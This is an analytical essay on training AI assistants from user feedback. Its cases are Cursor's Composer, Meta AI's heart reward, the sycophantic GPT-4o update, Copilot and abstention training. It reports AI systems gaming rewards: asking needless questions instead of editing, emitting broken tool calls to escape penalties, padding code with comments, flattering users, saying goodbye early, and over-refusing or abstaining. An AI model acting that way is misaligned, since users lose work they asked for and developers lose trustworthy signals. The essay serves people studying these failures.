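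An accuracy score of 0.78 means that the model beat the other five versions in the project in 78% of comparisons, not that it answered 78% of questions correctly. The scores therefore show that calibration got worse relative to those other versions, but not how overconfident the model became. A version that learned to prefer a persuasive style kept its calibration score of 0.64, but it also trained for a much shorter time. Breuch and Ferreira connect their result with a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that models tuned with RLHF gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Their own result comes from one very small model, so on its own it is weak support for a claim about current assistants.

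Users can also become overconfident. In the reading task, evaluators marked more wrong answers as certainly correct after tuning, though the faults in that experiment limit this finding too. In the programming task, their confidence shifted mostly towards 75%, perhaps because they knew that the problems were hard.

### When tuning improves accuracy

Preference-based fine-tuning has also reduced errors. For example, it roughly halved the rate at which InstructGPT invented information. In the corrected rerun of the reading experiment, a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences was enough to raise accuracy. Hindsight training made the shopping chatbot more truthful in Liang and colleagues' measurements, and it also improved the model's results on general truthfulness tests unrelated to shopping.

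In each of these cases, the judge seems to have had something to check the answer against. InstructGPT's labelers had the source text, the corrected reward model had the story, and the hindsight evaluator had the outcome of the purchase. When the judge has only the answer, it is more likely to favor persuasive writing. This is an inference from a few experiments that also differ in their models and tasks, but it fits the finding that approval of wrong outputs rose much less when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly.

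Comparisons between commercial models don't isolate the effect of preference-based fine-tuning well, because a company can change the underlying model, the example replies and the reward between two releases. If a newer release pleases users more and also makes fewer errors, we learn that the two can go together, but not which part of the training was responsible or whether a different reward would have reduced errors further.

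Rewarding accuracy alone also has a drawback for the user. When Wen and colleagues trained the reading model only on whether it chose the correct answer, nothing in the reward improved its explanations. The model answered correctly more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure. A user would get a better answer but still have to read the passage to find out whether to trust it. This problem did not occur with the programming model, where training on the full set of tests made evaluators both more confident and better calibrated.

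## Can a model ask too many questions to protect its score?

Rewarding only correct answers can leave the user with more to check. If training penalises only wrong answers, a model can avoid every penalty by never acting, which leaves the user with the whole job. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, found its coding agent, Composer, drifting towards this behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), a post on Cursor's website, describes how Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making edits that might go wrong. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the product Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) The facts about Composer below are Cursor's own account, not independent measurements.

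### A new version every five hours

Coding agents mostly learn in simulated environments, where the agent works on a copy of a software project and programs check the result. Jackson and colleagues think that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they also train Composer on its real users:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, and the editor records how users respond.
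2. Software turns those responses, drawn from billions of tokens of interaction, into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch any serious decline.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

A round of training takes about five hours, so the model being trained is nearly the same one that produced the behaviour in the data. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. But the short round also limits what the reward can include. Users typically react to a proposed edit within an hour, which is soon enough to count, but a bug that surfaces a month later is found too late to affect the reward.

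In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on the later Composer 2, said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the computing infrastructure, pointed out that in simulation the model can try one task 16 or 128 times and training can compare the attempts, whereas a real request gets one attempt. So if Composer asks a question, the training data don't contain the edit it might have made instead.

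Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, randomly assigning users to different versions. Agent edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't specify whether these changes are relative or in percentage points, and it gives no starting values, number of users or margins of error.

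All three figures could improve without the code getting any better. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests. Its edits persist 90% of the time on 80 of them and 50% of the time on the 20 riskier ones, so 82 of its 100 edits persist. If it answers the 20 risky requests with a question instead and the users give up, 72 of 80 edits persist. The rate rises from 82% to 90%, but users get ten fewer lasting edits. Latency would probably fall too, since a question is quicker to write than an edit, and users would have no bugs to complain about on those 20 requests. Nothing in the post suggests that the published gains came about this way, but ruling it out would take a different measure, such as lasting edits per 100 requests.

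### Broken tool calls

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, a short instruction in a fixed format that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so an invalid call could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain how training could encourage a behaviour whose examples it discards, but the usual method, policy-gradient training, would do so. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes this method as making actions that led to high reward more likely and actions that led to low reward less likely. On a hard task, valid calls mostly end in failure, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls gain some of the lost probability because their examples are discarded and so never penalised. On an easy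 task, valid calls earn rewards and become more likely, which makes broken calls less likely. The model would then break its calls mainly on tasks it was going to fail, without needing anything like a plan to cheat.

Discarding the examples also inflates the average score. If an agent succeeds on 70 tasks out of 100, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, its average score is 0.4. If 20 of the 30 failures turn into broken calls and disappear from the data, the average over the remaining 80 tasks is 0.75, even though the agent still completes 70 tasks.

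Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. The post doesn't mention how the company noticed it.

### Questions in place of edits

The second case is harder to judge because a clarifying question, unlike a broken tool call, is often the right reply. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but Composer wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Jackson and colleagues want it to clarify ambiguous requests and avoid over-eager editing, but they write that because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses". They add that without intervention, the share of replies with edits falls precipitously.

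They caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. The post includes a chart of the edit percentage over time, but it doesn't give the reward formula from before or after the change, the rate at which Composer asked questions, or the rate at which its edits were wrong. In the podcast, Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal for Composer 2. So outsiders can't tell how many of the extra questions were needless, or whether the model made more mistakes after the change than before it. The edit percentage doesn't settle either point, since an agent also makes no edit when the user only wants an explanation.

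Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training but also harder to get away with. They say a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, while real users who need something done are less forgiving, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. That is partly convincing, since someone who gets five questions and no code will eventually complain, and Cursor does track dissatisfied follow-ups. However, both of these hacks removed the evidence that would have exposed them. Broken calls dropped out of the data, and an edit that Composer never wrote couldn't be counted as failing to persist. The reward evidently gave too little weight to any annoyance the questions caused to stop the shift from editing to asking, and the company's monitoring caught it instead. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want,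 then raising it by definition gives a better model, but in both cases the reward did not capture what users wanted.

### Why the incentive never reverses

A small calculation shows how a reward can have this property. It is an illustration and not Cursor's formula. Suppose a bad edit scores −1 and everything else scores 0, including good edits and questions. If an edit is right with probability $p$, the expected scores are

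$$\text{edit} = -(1-p), \qquad \text{ask} = 0$$

Asking scores better than editing whenever $p$, the probability that the edit is right, is below 1. Even an edit that is 99% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.01, compared with 0 for asking. If the user's answer raises the chance of success to 95%, editing scores −0.05 and asking another question is still better, so a model perfectly optimized for this reward would never edit anything.

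Now let a good edit score +1, let each question cost 0.2, and let the edit that follows a question succeed 95% of the time. Editing at once has an expected score of $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$. Asking and then editing scores $0.95-0.05-0.2 = 0.7$. The model should edit at once when

$$2p-1 > 0.7, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 0.85$$

This is the ask-or-answer rule for questions whose answers leave some doubt. A bad edit scores 2 points less than a good one, so $L$ is 2. Asking a question lowers the score by 0.2 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

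The threshold moves a long way when one part of the reward changes:

| Reward | Edit at once when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Bad edit −1, everything else 0 | never |
| Good edit +1, bad edit −1, questions free | 0.95 |
| The same, with each question costing 0.2 | 0.85 |
| The same, but a question gets no credit for the edit that follows | 0.40 |

The last row shows the problem with scoring each reply on its own. A question then scores −0.2, with no credit for the edit that follows, so the model scores best by editing whenever $2p-1$ is above −0.2, which means whenever $p$ is above 40%. Between 40% and 85%, it guesses when it should ask. The same set of points can therefore produce too many questions or too few, depending on whether the later edit counts towards the question's score. The second row matches the experiments by Sun and colleagues, whose agents asked more burdensome questions when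 the reward left out the user's effort.

Some of Composer's extra questions were probably good ones. If a risky edit has a 60% chance of success, well below the threshold of 0.85, the model should ask first. Suppose the chances of success across requests are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Under the reward in the third row, always editing at once scores 0.5 on average, and always asking first scores 0.7. The best policy edits at once on 30% of requests and scores about 0.75. A fall in immediate edits from 100% to 30% would then be an improvement, and only a further fall would do harm, but a chart of the fall would not show where the harm begins.

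How many questions are too many depends on how clear the requests are, and many real requests aren't very clear. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median length of 390 characters for the task descriptions in CursorBench, which come from its own engineers' work, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. But a short description isn't always ambiguous, because an agent can often find the missing detail in the project's files.

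For Composer 2, Cursor built separate tests for the two opposite faults. One covers how the model handles ambiguous prompts, and the other covers questions it should answer without editing the code. The report's results section has scores for coding benchmarks but none for these two tests. The report also describes other habits that appeared during training, such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments and using only the terminal tool. The team watched for such habits and occasionally added a reward to counter one, an approach that depends on someone noticing the habit first.

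Composer 2's training also included a length penalty, which counts the model's text, tool calls and turns. The penalty rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so that the model handles easy requests quickly and can spend longer on hard ones. On its own, this penalty favours stopping early with a question, which is about the shortest way to end a task, so the reward for finished work has to outweigh it. Cursor doesn't report this effect, but a penalty meant to reduce user friction could increase friction in this way.

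### When holding back is an improvement

Cursor had already trained a model to hold back, with a reward that does reverse. Tab, its autocomplete system, predicts what a programmer will do next and may show a suggestion. Jain illustrates the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If she would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

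$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Tab should therefore show a suggestion when $p$ is above 25%. Silence is as safe here as a question is under the penalty-only reward, but an accepted suggestion earns something, so silence isn't always best. (The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

According to Jain, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both changes are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, then for every 1,000 suggestions that the old model showed, the number not accepted fell from 700 to about 487. The higher acceptance rate alone would not show that users still accepted as many suggestions, because the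 rate can rise while that number falls. The post has no figure that allows the same check for Composer.

A model can also improve its rate by sticking to easy cases. GitHub originally optimised Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. *The road to better completions*, published by GitHub, explains that this focus could wrongly favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to optimise for other measures as well, including how many suggested characters users accept and keep, and reports a 20% increase in that number. Like Composer, which made too few edits, Copilot could score well by avoiding anything difficult.

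### Refusing, hedging and abstaining

A model can avoid being marked wrong by asking a question, refusing, hedging, or saying it doesn't know. Asking usually burdens the user least, because her answer moves the task forward, while the other replies tend not to.

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score if the score counted only harmful replies, just as an agent that never edits does best under the penalty-only reward. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) measured one way training causes over-refusal. Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with harmless requests paired with normal answers. But harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and the model can learn to refuse whenever that wording appears. When the harmless examples came from Alpaca, a general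 collection of instructions, a Llama 2 model refused harmless test prompts much more often. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* then replaced the Alpaca examples with harmless requests built from the same wording as the harmful ones. This took far fewer harmless examples and kept refusals of harmless prompts much lower, while still making the model safer on harmful prompts.

That experiment used example replies and no reward, so strictly speaking the model had no score to protect. Like the Composer case, though, it had a gap in the training data. None of the Alpaca examples showed the model that refusing an innocent request that used alarming words was a mistake, and Composer's reward didn't count needless questions as mistakes.

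Blanket hedging is harder to catch, because a hedged reply still looks like an answer. Training may also reward it, since Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a preference for vague replies in reward models in 2025.

Warnings are useful only when they separate doubtful answers from sound ones. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, each unnoticed error wastes 12 minutes, and checking an answer takes one minute and catches any error. A user who never checks loses 240 minutes. If every answer carries the same warning and she heeds it, she spends 100 minutes checking. If the assistant flags only 25 answers, including 18 of the wrong ones, she spends 25 minutes checking those and loses 24 to the two missed errors, for a total of 49. The blanket warning doesn't show her which answers to check, and if she learns to ignore it, she loses 240 minutes again. Yet an evaluator who doesn't count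 warned answers as wrong would give the blanket version a perfect score.

Excessive abstention most closely resembles the penalty-only example, but it can arise even when the reward also gives credit for correct answers. A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) shows that answering then has an expected score of $2p-1$, where $p$ is the model's chance of being right. The model should therefore abstain when $p$ is below 50%, which is a reasonable threshold in theory.

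*KARL* (2026) found that training didn't settle there. The researchers tracked the shares of correct, wrong and abstaining replies to factual questions early in training. Under +1/0/−1 scoring, abstentions took over before the model had explored correct answers, and the model did not recover. The cause lies in how this kind of training compares replies. The model gives several replies to the same question, and each is judged by how far its score lies above or below the group's average. With $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong replies in a group of $G$, the average is $(n_c-n_w)/G$, so an abstention, which scores 0, is above average by

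$$\frac{n_w-n_c}{G}$$

Abstaining becomes more likely whenever wrong replies outnumber correct ones, which may be true of most questions early in training. A correct reply would gain even more, but the group may not contain one. If the model answers correctly one time in ten, 43% of groups of eight replies contain no correct reply. KARL found that groups containing only wrong and abstaining replies dominated what the model learned about abstaining.

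When every reply in a group is an abstention, all the scores are 0, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that question. If a model abstains 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight will be all abstentions. It could still discover correct answers in the other groups, but it attempts an answer so rarely that learning nearly stops. "I don't know" also fits any question, as does a stock request for more details, so a habit of giving either reply to hard questions can probably spread to easy ones.

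*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and notes that several other groups had run into parts of it in practice. The paper presents the result as a caveat to work by Kalai and colleagues, who in 2025 recommended scoring that penalises errors. Such penalties discourage guessing, whereas a test that gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" always favours a guess. The collapse doesn't refute their recommendation, and other researchers have reported success with +1/0/−1 scoring. But a developer can set the right threshold and still get a model that abstains far too often, because training may never reach the behaviour that the reward favours. The same could happen to a coding agent. If most of its early edits fail, asking questions will score better on average than editing, even under a reward that favours good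 edits, and the agent may stop editing before it has learned to edit well.

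## What has happened in assistants trained on their users' reactions?

Composer's users can at least run the code they react to, while people who talk to a general chatbot mostly react to text they can't quickly check. Meta ran a live experiment on using such reactions as a training reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model for Meta AI, the company's chatbot. The versions differed only in how much weight the reward gave to heart emojis, so the experiment can isolate that signal's effect. The other developers' accounts either describe several changes at once or involve no training experiment.

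### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to give it a heart, but only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. When a new user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. But people who already like a chatbot probably send more hearts and return more often, so this correlation doesn't show that a model that earns more hearts will keep more users. Han and colleagues published no retention figures from their live test.

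Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart, adding positive examples until they made up 10% of the data. A heart doesn't involve comparing two replies, which could make it harder to learn from. To check this, they took a public dataset of comparisons and split the pairs into single replies labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the original pairs.

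The labels are a bigger problem, because every message without a heart counts as a negative example, even a correct answer that the user read and acted on. Wang, Yang and colleagues described the same problem with using copying as a label. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal.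 Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so Han and colleagues left most of the data alone and used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

The language model was a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Its reward for helpfulness, based on expert annotators' comparisons, always had a weight of 0.7, and its safety reward had a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four replies to a prompt and trained on the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts:

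| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from live users, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains in hearts are small in absolute terms. Per million messages, the baseline version would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate one 1,097 and the aggressive one 1,280. The 95% interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to a version, and one enthusiastic user can send many hearts. The aggressive version's 28% gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

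Helpfulness scores fell by about 5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues write that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the 28% gain came from the aggressive version. They attribute the drop in helpfulness to a limited optimisation budget, in which more weight on hearts leaves less for the other goals. They had also found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated. As in the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, a signal can correlate with quality in ordinary replies and still make replies worse when training gives it more weight.

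The helpfulness score comes from a reward model that imitates annotators, so it doesn't measure an error rate, and Han and colleagues published no count of wrong answers. The two rows on safety come closest to measuring both sides of the trade. A false refusal is friction, because it sends a user with a harmless request elsewhere, and a safety violation is one kind of error. In the moderate version, false refusals fell by 1.1 points and violations rose by 1.4 points. A reward model that gives refusals low scores would encourage both changes. But the two rates cover different sets of test prompts, and Han and colleagues give no sample sizes for them, so the changes could be due to chance. Tripling the weight on hearts also didn't raise violations further.

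### Saying goodbye too early

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it answered each message with another farewell. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version and reported that it showed no visible reward hacking. However, in one of their sample comparisons with the baseline, the moderate version replied to a greeting by saying that it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

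Both versions trained on hearts also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. That could be an improvement, because many such questions are offers like "How can I help you further?", which take time to read and add little. The count doesn't separate these from clarifying questions, so it can't show whether the model asked too few questions. The repeated goodbyes are better evidence of a fault, since they were most common when the user's message was unclear. A question would have helped there, whereas a farewell leaves the user to start again. Composer drifted towards asking too many questions because its reward penalised bad edits but not questions, while Meta's model drifted towards ending the conversation because people send hearts when a conversation is ending.

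The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% gain. If the shares in the table also held in the live test, the aggressive version said "bye" in about 20,800 more messages per million than the baseline. If each of these messages was twice as likely as average to get a heart, the goodbyes added about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The rest most plausibly came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues observed. Replies contained more exclamation marks but were about as long as before, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Removing the goodbyes would therefore leave most of the gain in hearts, and perhaps most of the loss in helpfulness, in place.

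### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a model with a related fault to a far larger audience. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

After fine-tuning a model on example replies, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure things such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and also changed how memory was used and how fresh the data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been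 holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI hasn't disclosed the weights, but a small calculation with invented numbers shows how several changes can combine in this way. Suppose a candid reply initially leads a flattering one by 0.3 points of reward, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the optimum from the first section gives these results:

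| Changes adopted | Candid reply's lead | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5% |
| One | 0.18 | 14% |
| Two | 0.06 | 35% |
| All three | −0.06 | 65% |

Each change alone raises the share of flattering replies by 9 or 10 percentage points, but together they raise it by 60. Favourable results from testing the changes separately are therefore weak evidence about the combined model.

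OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its usual evaluations of abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. Although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, the release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI tracked hallucinations (statements that a model invents), but mostly to follow overall progress rather than to decide whether to block a launch. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

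*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The version OpenAI released was called HH internally. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too prone to keep conversations going and to validate users.

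The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. In that case, OpenAI also had a problem with how it passed on the warning, and a better test alone might not have been enough.

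OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

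That finding is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and no published experiment supports it. In writing, OpenAI more cautiously gave an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. Outsiders cannot compare the update with a version that lacked only the thumbs signal. Meta's experiment makes the diagnosis more plausible, because its versions differed only in the weight given to approval, and the greater weight changed the tone in a similar direction.

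The complaints also don't prove that the A/B test misjudged what users liked. They came from the company's most vocal users, and the average user may well have still preferred HH. Someone who receives one flattering reply may enjoy it, while people who compare many replies online can see that the praise doesn't depend on the idea. OpenAI itself criticized the test for lacking signals that could reveal sycophancy in enough detail.

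By the criteria in the first section, the flattery wasn't a product choice, because OpenAI had already written that its models should avoid it. But the company did choose to release the model despite the testers' doubts, and it based that decision on the same kind of approval that had probably caused the flattery. An A/B test of user satisfaction is a poor safeguard for a model trained on user satisfaction, because a flaw in that signal affects both the training and the test.

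### Return visits as a longer-term signal

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the rollback, the company said it was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could help if users give the longer-term feedback after discovering the errors, as in the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues collected.

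Return visits don't meet that condition. If the employees' account is right, HH increased daily returns as well as immediate preference, so rewarding return visits would have favoured the same model. People return to a tool that solves their problems, but they may also return to one that praises them. In 2024 OpenAI ran a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the participants with the worst mental and social outcomes, on average, were those who used it most. This result can't show whether heavy use caused the problems, since lonely people may also use a chatbot more, but it does mean that heavy use isn't a reliable measure of benefit.

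The rollback also restored a version from late March, called GG internally, that had some of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI didn't go back further because the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. A company that sells one model for every purpose may therefore have to choose between fewer coding errors and less flattery until it can train a model with both.

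Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. In an extreme case of an agreeable error, ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. But HH was in use for only a few days, and the cases span the spring and summer of 2025, so the thumbs signal in that update can't explain most of them. We also can't tell from reports of crises how often ChatGPT made such errors.

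### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement or rough measurements, even when A/B results look good. This commitment would have applied directly to HH. OpenAI was also adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to give hands-on testing more weight, and considered an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

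These measures mostly change who can stop a release. OpenAI has published no figure for how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings now have in training. It also gave no error rate for the April update, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model answered more factual questions wrongly than its predecessor or mainly praised bad ideas more often.

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating when it was released in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, a French article from 2026, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 gives over two thirds fewer sycophantic replies than earlier models. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways, so the drop can't be attributed to a change in how OpenAI uses feedback.

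Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. By then customers could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". Such a choice may satisfy people who only want a warmer tone, but it doesn't help when a user picks the friendly version and then needs to hear that she is wrong.

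### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

Developers could test for flattery and remove it, but a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude suggests that users also approve of other replies that may work against them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with a tool designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to false beliefs, moral judgements that aren't really her own, or actions that don't fit her values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the person did afterwards.

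The most common kind of severe case, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

Claude's help with romantic messages shows the trade between effort and error. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it wrote some users complete texts, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Users appeared to send these texts with little or no change, which saved them the work of deciding what they wanted to say. Some later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". If Claude had asked what they felt or wanted, answering would have taken more effort but might have prevented the regret. A user could easily give a thumbs-up before she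 had any reason for regret.

The ratings don't show that the risky replies caused the approval. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and conversations about relationships may attract more thumbs-up than conversations about spreadsheets, however Claude replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also note that the result could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and someone who knowingly asks for a finished message may be content with it. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any model, because the people who give ratings may also have changed.

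This study didn't train a model on the ratings either, but it did test a preference model (also called a reward model) that developers had trained specifically to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, the model sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more disempowerment potential, and it didn't reliably discourage such replies. So replacing raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a trained reward model doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

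Rare cases like these are also hard to see in an average. If a new version doubled the rate of severe cases from one conversation in a thousand to two, a small improvement in tone across the other 998 could easily outweigh any complaints from those two.

### Counting the code that programmers keep

Programmers who use GitHub Copilot give more informative feedback than a heart reaction, because they accept or ignore each suggestion and later keep or delete the code. GitHub adopted a metric that counts retained characters, so a suggestion that someone accepts and then deletes earns no credit. GitHub reports that its new model increased this count, raised the acceptance rate by 12% and cut latency by 35%. These improvements could all make coding quicker, but none of the metrics measures how many bugs remain in the retained code.

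GitHub's system had once favored short suggestions, but an early version of the model, trained by reinforcement learning, produced completions that were too long and full of unnecessary comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and added a penalty for needless commentary. It says only that the reward covered the quality, relevance and helpfulness of the code, so the cause isn't public. One likely reason is that a comment almost never stops a program from compiling or makes it fail a test, and it can look helpful to a judge that reads the code, even though the programmer has to spend time reading or deleting it.

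Counting retained characters might not have prevented this, because many people leave harmless comments in place. GitHub instead combines several checks. It runs suggestions in real projects to see whether the code builds and passes its tests, has a language model judge them, asks programmers to try new models, and finally runs A/B tests. The first check measures errors directly, but GitHub hasn't published the pass rates. It has published a comparison with a general-purpose OpenAI model on a public code-completion benchmark, but that doesn't show whether the new Copilot makes fewer errors than the old one.

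### What the developers measured and published

The table sets these cases beside Composer. For Claude, the signal is one that the researchers observed without training on it:

| Assistant | Signal | Friction measured | Error measured | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, 2025 | Hearts | False refusals 14.9% → 13.8% (moderate) or 14.6% (aggressive); closing questions roughly halved | Safety violations 11.4% → 12.8% or 12.7%; no factual error rate published | Meta's researchers |
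| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other rewards | None published | No error rate published | OpenAI, and employees interviewed by The New York Times |
| Copilot completions, 2025 | First acceptance rate, later also retained characters and other measures | Latency down 35% | Build and test results collected; no error rate published | GitHub |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | Users' responses to edits and messages | Latency down 10.3%; dissatisfied follow-ups down 3.13% | No error rate published | Cursor |
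| Claude, 2026 | Thumbs-up, observed only | None published | Severe potential for distorted beliefs in under 1 in 1,000 conversations; no error rate published | Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere |

Latency and refusals are easy to log, but someone has to check an answer to find out whether it is wrong. That may be why the friction column contains more live measurements than the error column. The gap matters because a very small rise in errors can cancel the time saved by reducing friction. Suppose a chatbot goes from ending 20 of every 100 replies with a question to ending 10 that way, and each question takes three seconds to read. Users save 30 seconds per 100 replies. If an unnoticed error wastes 12 minutes, one extra error in 2,400 replies cancels that saving. An increase of that size, about 0.04 percentage points, would be too small to see in counts of hearts or thumbs.

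## How can the trade-off be detected?

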